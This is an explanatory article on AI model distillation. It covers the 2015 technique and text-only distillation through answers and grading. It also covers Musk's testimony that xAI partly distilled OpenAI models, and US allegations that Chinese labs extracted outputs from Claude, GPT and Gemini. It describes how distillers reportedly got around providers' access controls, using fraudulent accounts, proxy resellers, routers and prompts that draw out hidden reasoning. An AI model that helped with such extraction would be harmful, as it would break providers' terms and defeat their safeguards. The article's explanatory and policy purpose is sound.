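# Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI models, and the US case against Chinese labs for distillation

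## What distillation is and how it became a dispute

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of another, the teacher. Companies usually distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run and perform nearly as well. Distillation became a political issue in 2025, when American officials and companies began to accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The dispute grew more complicated in April 2026, when Elon Musk testified that his company xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own.

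What a developer can do with somebody else's model depends on how much of it they can see. The original distillation method was designed for developers with full access to the model.

### The 2015 method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, gave distillation its name in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited the basic idea to earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The Google researchers wanted one small network that behaved like the most accurate system, which was often an average of many networks and far too slow to offer to the public.

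They started from the observation that a classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, may give one person's 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and for another person's 2 the odds may be reversed. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, information that the plain label "2" doesn't contain.

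Numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on training, though, so Hinton and colleagues softened them first. A network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible answer $i$, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. At $T = 20$, the probability of the 3 in the example rises from a millionth of the 2's probability to about half of it, and the probability of the 7 rises from a billionth to a little over a third. The order stays the same, and the differences are now large enough to learn from.

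The student then trains at the same temperature to match the teacher's softened probabilities, and also to predict the correct label where somebody knows it. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the correct answer and $\lambda$ for the weight on the label. The quantity that training minimises (the loss) is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \lambda\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

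The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is ordinary training on the right answer, at temperature 1, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they gave it a considerably lower weight. The first term's effect on the student's training shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly the same when the temperature changes.

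On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the usual way made 146 errors on the test images, and a larger one made 67. When the small network was trained to match the large one at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

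The method carries over to language models almost unchanged. There the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model produces a new set of probabilities over its whole vocabulary at every step. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a loss that, in the symbols used above, comes to

$$L = -\sum_i p(i \mid c)\,\log q(i \mid c)$$

Here $i$ indexes the candidates for the next token, $c$ is the text so far, and $p$ and $q$ are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The formula is the first term of the 2015 loss without temperature, applied at each token.

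### What an outsider can do

Outsiders normally reach a commercial model through an API, the paid interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, usually as text. A developer who wants a student to match the teacher's probabilities needs those probabilities for each next token, over a vocabulary that both models share, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) therefore treats this kind of distillation as impractical for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Many APIs once returned token probabilities, but according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), many companies have since restricted them because of the risk that customers would use them to extract the model.

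An outsider can still learn a lot from text alone. For example, is there a whole number $n$ for which $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$ is divisible by 2024? There is none. The first three terms factorise into $n(n+1)(n+2)$, a product of consecutive numbers, which is always even. Adding 1 makes the total odd, and an odd number is never divisible by 2024, which is even.

The simplest way to distill a model is to train another on its answers. The developer sends thousands of questions to the teacher, stores each reply with its question, discards the poor replies and fine-tunes the student on the rest, adjusting its parameters so that each remaining reply becomes more probable, token by token. The 2015 loss used the teacher's whole probability distribution, but a stored reply records only the token the teacher produced at each step, so the probabilities of the alternatives are lost. Using many carefully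 selected replies makes up for some of this missing information. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a typical case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

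If the stored reply to the question about 2024 is just "no", the student learns almost nothing from it. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, teaches it much more. The model might try $n = 1, 2, 3$, get 7, 25 and 61, note that all are odd, look for a reason and find the factorisation before answering. A student trained on many such traces learns how to break a problem down, and Libon and colleagues call them an especially rich training signal. Providers know this, and OpenAI shows users only summaries of the reasoning in its o-series models. But a developer can ask the teacher to write out new working for an existing answer, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports prompts that did this at scale. Even ordinary visible answers may be enough. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*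 (2025) makes this point about o1, whose answers proceed in steps although OpenAI hid the reasoning behind them.

A developer can also have the student write answers and the teacher grade them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and training adjusts its parameters to make better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher, accessed only through text, and a small Alibaba model as the student. For each question, the teacher wrote four answers and the student made eight attempts. The teacher compared the two sets and wrote a weighted checklist of what a good solution should contain. It then marked each attempt against the checklist without being told the attempt's source. The reward was the weight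 of the items passed divided by the total weight.

The question about 2024 is one of theirs. Here are the marks for two of the student's eight attempts, one partly right and one with an invented derivation that ended in a guess of 337:

| Item on the checklist | Weight | Partly right attempt | Invented attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | pass | pass |
| Notices that the expression is odd and 2024 is even | 5 | fail | fail |
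| Factorises the first three terms correctly | 4 | pass | fail |
| Each step follows from the last | 5 | pass | fail |
| No invented numbers or guesses | 3 | pass | fail |
| Reward | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

A judge that gave each attempt a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, a much weaker signal. The student trains only on the teacher's scores, never on its text, so a definition of distillation has to cover judgments as well as outputs. Hong and colleagues also repeated the exercise with a teacher whose probabilities they could read. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, text-only grading beat the methods that used those probabilities.

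### Testing against another model

A developer may put the question about 2024 to its own model and a competitor's just to see which gets it right. This is validation, and it trains neither model. Hong and colleagues did this before any training. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, one of their teachers scored 76 percent and the untrained student scored 24 percent.

Validation becomes training when the developer uses the results to update its model. If it fine-tunes the model on the competitor's answers to questions the model missed, or uses the competitor's scores as rewards, that is distillation, whatever the developer calls it. A middle case is a developer that uses the scores to choose which of two finished versions to release. The competitor's model has influenced the product, but "validation" still seems the right word because the scores haven't changed any parameters.

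The provider of the competitor's model may not be able to tell the difference, because it sees the requests but not how the answers are used. Anthropic says a single prompt can look harmless, so it looks for huge volumes of near-identical prompts that target one narrow ability and are spread across coordinated accounts. This pattern is reasonable evidence that somebody is building a dataset, but weaker evidence of what the dataset is for, since a large, repetitive test could produce some of the same pattern.

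### Accepted uses, and where permission comes in

All of these uses belong mainly to post-training, the stages of development after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text. Distillation can speed up those stages or replace parts of them, but it does not copy the teacher model itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) told senators that stealing a model means stealing the file that holds its parameters, probably several terabytes for a leading system, and that distillation cannot provide that file. Helen Toner runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

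She also listed uses that nobody minds. Large AI companies routinely distil their own best models into lighter ones, and Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Because Google owns both the larger and smaller models, it can use the full method. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes saving storage by keeping an approximation built from a limited number of tokens, instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Academics distil commercial models too, and the companies largely accept it as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. That condition can be hard to apply. Several members of Hong's team, for example, work at Tencent, a Chinese company that develops its own models, and they published their method and code for anyone to use.

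Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Users don't have to go through an API, so they can read every probability the model produces and apply the 2015 method as written. The teacher whose probabilities Hong and colleagues could read was an open-weight model.

For closed models, permission comes from the terms of service, the contract a user accepts to get access. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal, and Toner describes what the American companies complained of as a contractual violation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA,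 CISA and FBI, acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Officials and companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, which means distilling a competitor's model without permission, usually by evading the controls on who may use it.

### The dispute in outline

In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Nolan noted reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare. A White House memo made the accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Musk testified on 30 April in the Oakland trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, which Legum (2026)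 covered in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. On 8 September the three security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. A day later China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. On 17 November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese documents that traced how distillation spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China.

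## What Musk admitted under oath

Musk made the admission as the plaintiff in a lawsuit that was not about distillation. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and given it $38 million. He claimed that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had won his money and help by promising to build a nonprofit, and had then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. According to Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026), he wanted both men removed from their posts, and he wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm.

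OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. They also argued that Musk was suing to hold OpenAI back and help xAI, as Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial* (2026). That argument made xAI relevant to Musk's possible motive. xAI's training methods had no bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its word to a donor, and they came up only briefly.

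### The exchange

On Thursday 30 April, Musk's third day on the stand, William Savitt, the lawyer for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, asked him whether he knew what distillation was. Musk said it meant using one AI model to train another. Savitt asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI. Musk replied, "Generally all the AI companies." When Savitt took this as a yes, Musk said, "Partly."

Savitt then asked more broadly whether OpenAI's technology had played any part in xAI's development. Musk answered, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

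This version comes from WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, which presents it as the best its reporter could capture, not as an official transcript. WIRED added the bracketed words "do that" to complete the remark about all the AI companies. People outside the courtroom could not listen to the testimony to check the wording. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* lists 4 May as the first day of public audio, after Musk had testified, and prohibits recording.

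Reports of Musk's wording differ slightly. TechRound quotes The New York Times as reporting that he said, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." That version lacks the word "all", and in it Musk uses the verb "distill" himself. Both versions include "partly".

The more important difference is in how Reuters and WIRED arrange the testimony. Reuters condensed it into one sentence, in which Musk says that xAI used OpenAI to train its own models and adds the remark about validation. A reader could easily take the remark as an explanation of the admission, which would mean Musk may have admitted only to tests. In WIRED's version, the remark answers a separate and much broader question, and "partly" stands by itself. WIRED's version is the better one to rely on because it keeps each answer with its question.

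Journalists also differed in how firmly they interpreted Musk's answer. WIRED wrote that he "seemed to indicate" that xAI had used OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported that he admitted it "to some extent". *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* treated it as settled that xAI, at least, had done so.

### What "partly" could mean

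Musk could have been describing at least four different things in his answers. The table compares each with his definition of distillation and with his later word, "validate". Grok is xAI's chatbot and the family of models behind it.

| What xAI might have done | Distillation, on Musk's definition? | Does "validate" describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Grok on answers from OpenAI's models | Yes | No |
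| Had OpenAI's models grade Grok's answers, and trained Grok on the grades | Yes | Loosely |
| Compared Grok with OpenAI's models in tests, and trained on nothing from them | No | Yes |
| Collected ChatGPT's text by accident, along with the rest of the web | Doubtful | No |

Musk defined distillation broadly. His definition doesn't mention copied text or a large teacher and a small student, so it covers a model that learns from another model's grades as well as one that learns from its answers. It doesn't cover testing, because testing doesn't train a model. Savitt then asked whether xAI had done "that" with OpenAI, referring to the definition Musk had just given, so the accurate answer would have been no if xAI had only compared test scores.

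The narrower reading could be right. Musk distrusted Savitt's questions and had complained the day before that they were designed to trick him and had no simple answers, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). He might therefore have said "partly" just to avoid a flat yes. He might also have been thinking of model testing from the start and only found the word for it one question later.

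But a witness who quarrels with yes-or-no questions could also have said "no, we only test against them", and in the reported exchange Musk didn't. He mentioned validation only when Savitt asked about any use at all, and he didn't withdraw his earlier answer. The more natural reading is therefore that he meant training of some kind.

Musk's two answers fit together best if xAI used an OpenAI model to grade Grok's attempts at problems. An executive might well call that validating Grok, and training Grok on the grades would be distillation by Musk's own definition. This reading may still be wrong. Training Grok directly on the OpenAI models' answers would fit "partly" equally well, and Musk could have been changing the subject when he mentioned validation.

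The word "partly" could mean that OpenAI's models were among several teacher models, that xAI used them for some versions of Grok but not others, or that Musk accepted only part of what Savitt was suggesting. Under any of these readings, it doesn't indicate how much distillation took place.

### What Musk did not say

Musk did not name any OpenAI or xAI model. Reuters reported in its headline that xAI used ChatGPT to train Grok, but neither name appears in the exchange as WIRED printed it. It matters which OpenAI model xAI used, because answers from an early chatbot would mostly have taught Grok to talk like an assistant, whereas a later reasoning model could have taught it how to work through mathematics or code.

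He gave no dates either. xAI started in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, and *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* calls it unsurprising that a latecomer would try to learn from the leader. Musk's answer would fit a new company that borrows once to get its first model working, but it would also fit one that sends every new version to a competitor's model for grading, which is a different practice.

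Musk also did not say how much of OpenAI's text xAI had used. The amount would be an imperfect guide to its effect on Grok, since a small, carefully chosen set could have made more difference than a large one.

He also didn't say how xAI got the material. Its engineers might have paid for ordinary API accounts, gone through an intermediary, or downloaded collections of ChatGPT's replies that other people had published. Savitt didn't ask whether OpenAI had agreed to any of it. OpenAI's terms of service make permission unlikely for a direct competitor, but they allow some exceptions, and whether xAI broke the terms depends on facts Musk didn't give. Semafor guessed that Musk might feel entitled to distill ChatGPT because he had helped start OpenAI and believed that others had stolen it from him, but Musk did not offer that justification in the exchange.

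Neither OpenAI nor xAI immediately responded to WIRED's request for comment. OpenAI also did not respond to a request for comment before *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* was published.

### Why the questioning stopped, and how the trial ended

Savitt was trying to establish what Musk knew, when he knew it and whether his objection was sincere. According to Lopatto and Robertson's coverage of the cross-examination, Savitt asked whether Musk had read the plan for a for-profit arm, why Musk had once seemed content for OpenAI to become less open, and whether each of Musk's own companies was run for profit. For that purpose, "partly" was probably enough. It put on record that Musk, who was suing OpenAI, ran a competitor that had used OpenAI's work, and asking more about training data would have added little.

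Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also kept the case narrow by excluding expert testimony about the risk of human extinction and allowing only limited questions about the safety of AI products.

The trial ended on 18 May without returning to distillation in any significant way. Nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jury had not ruled on the merits, and The Decoder (2026) found that the jurors had answered only questions about the deadline on the verdict form.

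Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge had suggested it would be difficult. The appeal would concern the deadline, and if it succeeded, the case would move on to OpenAI's promises to its donors. The court did not need to decide whether what Musk had said about distillation was true, and the verdict did not do so.

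### Earlier signs

People have suspected that Grok learned from ChatGPT almost since Grok launched. In December 2023, soon after its wide release, security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of Grok refusing a request, saying "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* reported the episode and noted that xAI did not deny it.

On 9 December, Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, said the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He said the problem was very rare, had come as a huge surprise, and would not occur in later versions. He added that xAI had used no OpenAI code. Daily Dot quoted his explanation in full.

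The explanation is plausible. People had been posting ChatGPT's replies online for a year, including refusals, and a model that learns to predict text from the web will learn to produce some of the same sentences. Many readers were unconvinced, according to Daily Dot, and Best of AI reported a rival suspicion that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on public datasets of ChatGPT's replies. Developers usually teach a model how to answer users during fine-tuning, and a model could easily learn to refuse in another company's name at that stage. But a screenshot of one refusal can't show when in training Grok learned the phrase, or whether anyone at xAI intended it.

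Babuschkin gave his assurance about code after some users asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase, according to The Hindu. It doesn't settle whether xAI distilled OpenAI's models, because distillation requires only a model's answers or grades.

Musk's testimony makes the suspicion of 2023 more credible without confirming it. He gave no dates, so xAI could have picked up ChatGPT's text by accident in 2023 and started using OpenAI's models deliberately later. But an accident can't easily explain why he spoke of using one model to train another and described the use of other AIs as standard practice.

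Anthropic's decision to block xAI is weaker evidence. WIRED reports that Anthropic stopped xAI from using its models for coding some time after August 2025, but gives no reason. The block implies that xAI's staff had been writing software with a competitor's model, which is distillation only if the company also trains a model on the code or the conversations. The block also concerned Anthropic's models, whereas Savitt asked about OpenAI's.

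The two sides still did business despite the block. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

### How far to trust the testimony

The strongest reason to believe Musk about xAI is that he had little to gain by saying it. He was under oath, and his answer embarrassed xAI in front of OpenAI, the competitor he was suing, and gave OpenAI grounds for a possible complaint. The timing was also poor because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Musk had declined to answer questions about SpaceX for that reason. He described xAI as a company of a few hundred people, and the head of a company that size would probably know if it was training on a competitor's models, though perhaps not exactly how.

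Musk had some reason to make xAI look small, since OpenAI's lawyers said he was suing to help a competitor. On the day he admitted the distillation, he also ranked xAI behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open-weight models. Both statements made xAI look like a company trailing the leaders. Still, this benefit seems too slight to explain a false confession.

Musk was not a careful witness. Lopatto and Robertson noticed that he told the judge he had given some Tesla cars to individuals at OpenAI, although both sides had already agreed in writing that the cars were a contribution to OpenAI itself. A document shown later that day supported the written version. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists other missteps, including his testimony that he never loses his temper, which he gave shortly before raising his voice at Savitt. This carelessness is a reason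 not to read too much into his choice of the word "validate". It casts less doubt on his basic concession, which he could have avoided with a simple denial.

His claim about everybody else deserves less trust. He named no other company and didn't say how he knew, and the claim made xAI's conduct look ordinary. It also matched a position he had taken in public. *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company* reports that earlier in 2026, when Anthropic complained of "distillation attacks" by Chinese companies, Musk accused Anthropic of stealing its training data.

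*Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* says tech workers had "widely assumed" that American labs distil one another's models to avoid falling behind. Semafor calls distillation common practice in AI, but it means the technique in general, including the uncontroversial case of a company distilling its own models. The tech workers' assumption is some evidence, particularly when they move between the companies concerned, but it may rest on the same few rumours and doesn't identify who distilled whom. Training records, a provider's logs or testimony from engineers who did the work would be much better evidence.

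Musk's remark about validation has firmer support, since WIRED reports that American labs have used each other's models to test progress and assess safety. Even this practice has led to disputes over access. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its Claude coding models, alleging that OpenAI had violated its terms of service. WIRED doesn't report that OpenAI trained anything on Claude, so the alleged violation may have been something else.

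## What American companies and agencies allege about Chinese labs

Chinese developers face the same basic charge as xAI, that they trained their models on a competitor's outputs, but nobody at a Chinese company has admitted this under oath, even partly, as Musk did. Instead, American providers say they found the distillation in their own records, which for the most part only they can read.

Outsiders can therefore check some of these claims much more easily than others. Some are documented in a published record that anyone can look up. Many more are attributed to a company or agency that says it has seen the evidence but hasn't released it. The rest are inferred and go beyond what the accuser could have observed, such as a conclusion about a company's whole strategy drawn from a stream of requests.

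### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

The earliest complaint concerned R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released in January 2025. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon afterwards and opened an investigation with Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, goes further, reporting that both companies claimed DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. Neither account includes a finding from the investigation, so the evidence they offer for the claim about R1 is thin.

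OpenAI made a fuller complaint on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, which it also published. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work while preparing R1's successor.

OpenAI's most specific claim was that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions (*OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report in The News). The alleged methods included third-party routers, which pass requests along and can hide their origin. OpenAI runs the accounts, so it could have seen this. But "associated with" could mean a work email address or a much looser connection, which affects how confidently anyone can blame DeepSeek.

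OpenAI also wrote that it "knows" DeepSeek employees developed code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. It gave no source in the sentence Reuters quoted. Automated requests are the normal way to use an API, so the code is incriminating only if it was meant for distillation. The claim also covers other companies' models, whose traffic OpenAI can't see, though OpenAI may have seen the code itself or heard about it from another lab. An outsider has less reason to rely on this claim than on the one about accounts.

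A third claim was about proxy resellers, which resell access to a model and hide who is using it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies use networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls. Anthropic described the same trade from its own records eleven days later. It is fairly credible that the resale market exists, because two providers with separate logs reported it, although neither published the logs.

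OpenAI said that the distillation it had seen on its platform was largely tied to China and occasionally to Russia. The cases it detected may not be representative of all the distillation that took place. OpenAI doesn't sell access in China, so a Chinese developer has to disguise itself, and providers look for signs of disguise. An American competitor could open a business account in its own name and send requests that look like any other customer's.

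OpenAI's last claim was that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Cleaning and training happen on the developer's own computers, where OpenAI has no logs. Unless it had a source inside one of the companies, OpenAI inferred this, perhaps from the pattern of requests or from published Chinese research.

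The passages that reporters quoted from the letter contain no account names, log entries or request counts. OpenAI had commercial reasons to complain, since DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid ones. But a company takes a real risk if it writes to Congress in its own name and its records don't support what it says. The letter is good evidence that people connected with DeepSeek were using OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI forbids, but weaker evidence that R1 owed its abilities to those models.

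John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said on the day of the letter that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times. He stated as fact an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had set out to investigate a year earlier.

### Anthropic's and Google's disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each company.

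| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
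| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek is at the centre of the political dispute, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of these exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths. A small number of exchanges could still be valuable, and DeepSeek's included requests that used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

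Metadata is the information sent with a request, such as the network address and account details. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It reported that the DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which unrelated customers would be unlikely to do.

The MiniMax case is the most persuasive. Anthropic says it found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A coordinated switch on that scale looks like a team collecting the best available answers, although ordinary customers also move to new models. Anthropic published its suspicion after MiniMax released its model,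 so outsiders could not use the release to test it. They can check MiniMax's announcements but not the traffic.

Anthropic wrote that it was making "the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released only a description of the evidence. It published one prompt, an approximation of those it had seen, and no addresses, logs or account records. There are reasonable grounds for withholding these, including protecting customers' privacy and not teaching distillers what to avoid. But it means the figures and names are Anthropic's claims, without published records to support them.

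Some of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted may also have been ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese programmers who want it for everyday work also have to use resellers. Anthropic reported that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, but did not explain how it separated the two in its counts. The MiniMax traffic consisted of coding and tool use, which are also common uses of Claude among engineers. Anthropic says the traffic didn't look like normal use, and the repetitive pattern does suggest that somebody was building a dataset.

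In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It said they had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report published by Euronext.

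Those numbers come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or roughly 26 per account, which a single programmer could easily produce. No individual account would have looked suspicious on volume alone, so Anthropic's case depends on its evidence that the accounts worked together and that Alibaba was behind them. "Operators affiliated with" Alibaba could mean employees, contractors or a supplier that sells training data.

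Google's complaint is the least specific. In a report published on the same day as OpenAI's letter, it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Google names no company or country in the passages that Computer Weekly quotes. Yet in written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. Google's evidence supports the claim that somebody was distilling Gemini, but judging by the quoted passages, the claim that the culprit was Chinese is an inference.

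Mahmood's list of accusers also included xAI. Two weeks later, Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, and the model's quality surprised the American industry. About a week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build K3. He called this "stealing proprietary US technology". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

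Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, which he suggested was a Guinness World Record.

This timing makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. Fable 5 could still have made a smaller contribution, since most distilled data goes into post-training, which can take in new answers late. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, which implies that some people had access before the date Xian gave. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers more than a month before it launched K3. Kratsios's accusation also covered American models in general, including older versions of Claude that had been available for much longer.

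So the timing doesn't refute the accusation, but nothing officials released in July established it either. At that stage it was only an allegation, without even a count of requests to support it.

OpenAI was more cautious than the White House, even though it has its own logs. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that K3 was "pretty good" and that it was too early to say whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. He spoke within hours of Kratsios's post.

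By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's own models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The alleged campaign tried to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models hide from users, and OpenAI began disrupting it in July. The campaign involved 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts, according to Downing (2026) in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

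That is about four requests per account, and less than half a percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. The number is small for a campaign described as "wide-scale", but the campaign wasn't necessarily trivial, because hidden reasoning may be worth far more per request than ordinary answers. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI tied only parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and offered no hard evidence for the connection. OpenAI also began its countermeasures in the month K3 came out, so some of the requests may have come too late to contribute to it.

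Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have now all accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Because Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own records, their agreement makes it more likely that Moonshot does this. But nobody outside Moonshot can observe how much any particular model contributed to K3.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, published a joint advisory that extended the accusations to six companies. The table shows the main allegations as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. "Not given" means the summary omits the detail.

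| Company | American models | Period | What it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Since late 2024 | Outputs, in organised campaigns |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | From mid-2025 | Millions of exchanges for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Outputs to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code | Not given | Reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
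| StepFun | Not given | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and coding ability |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens |

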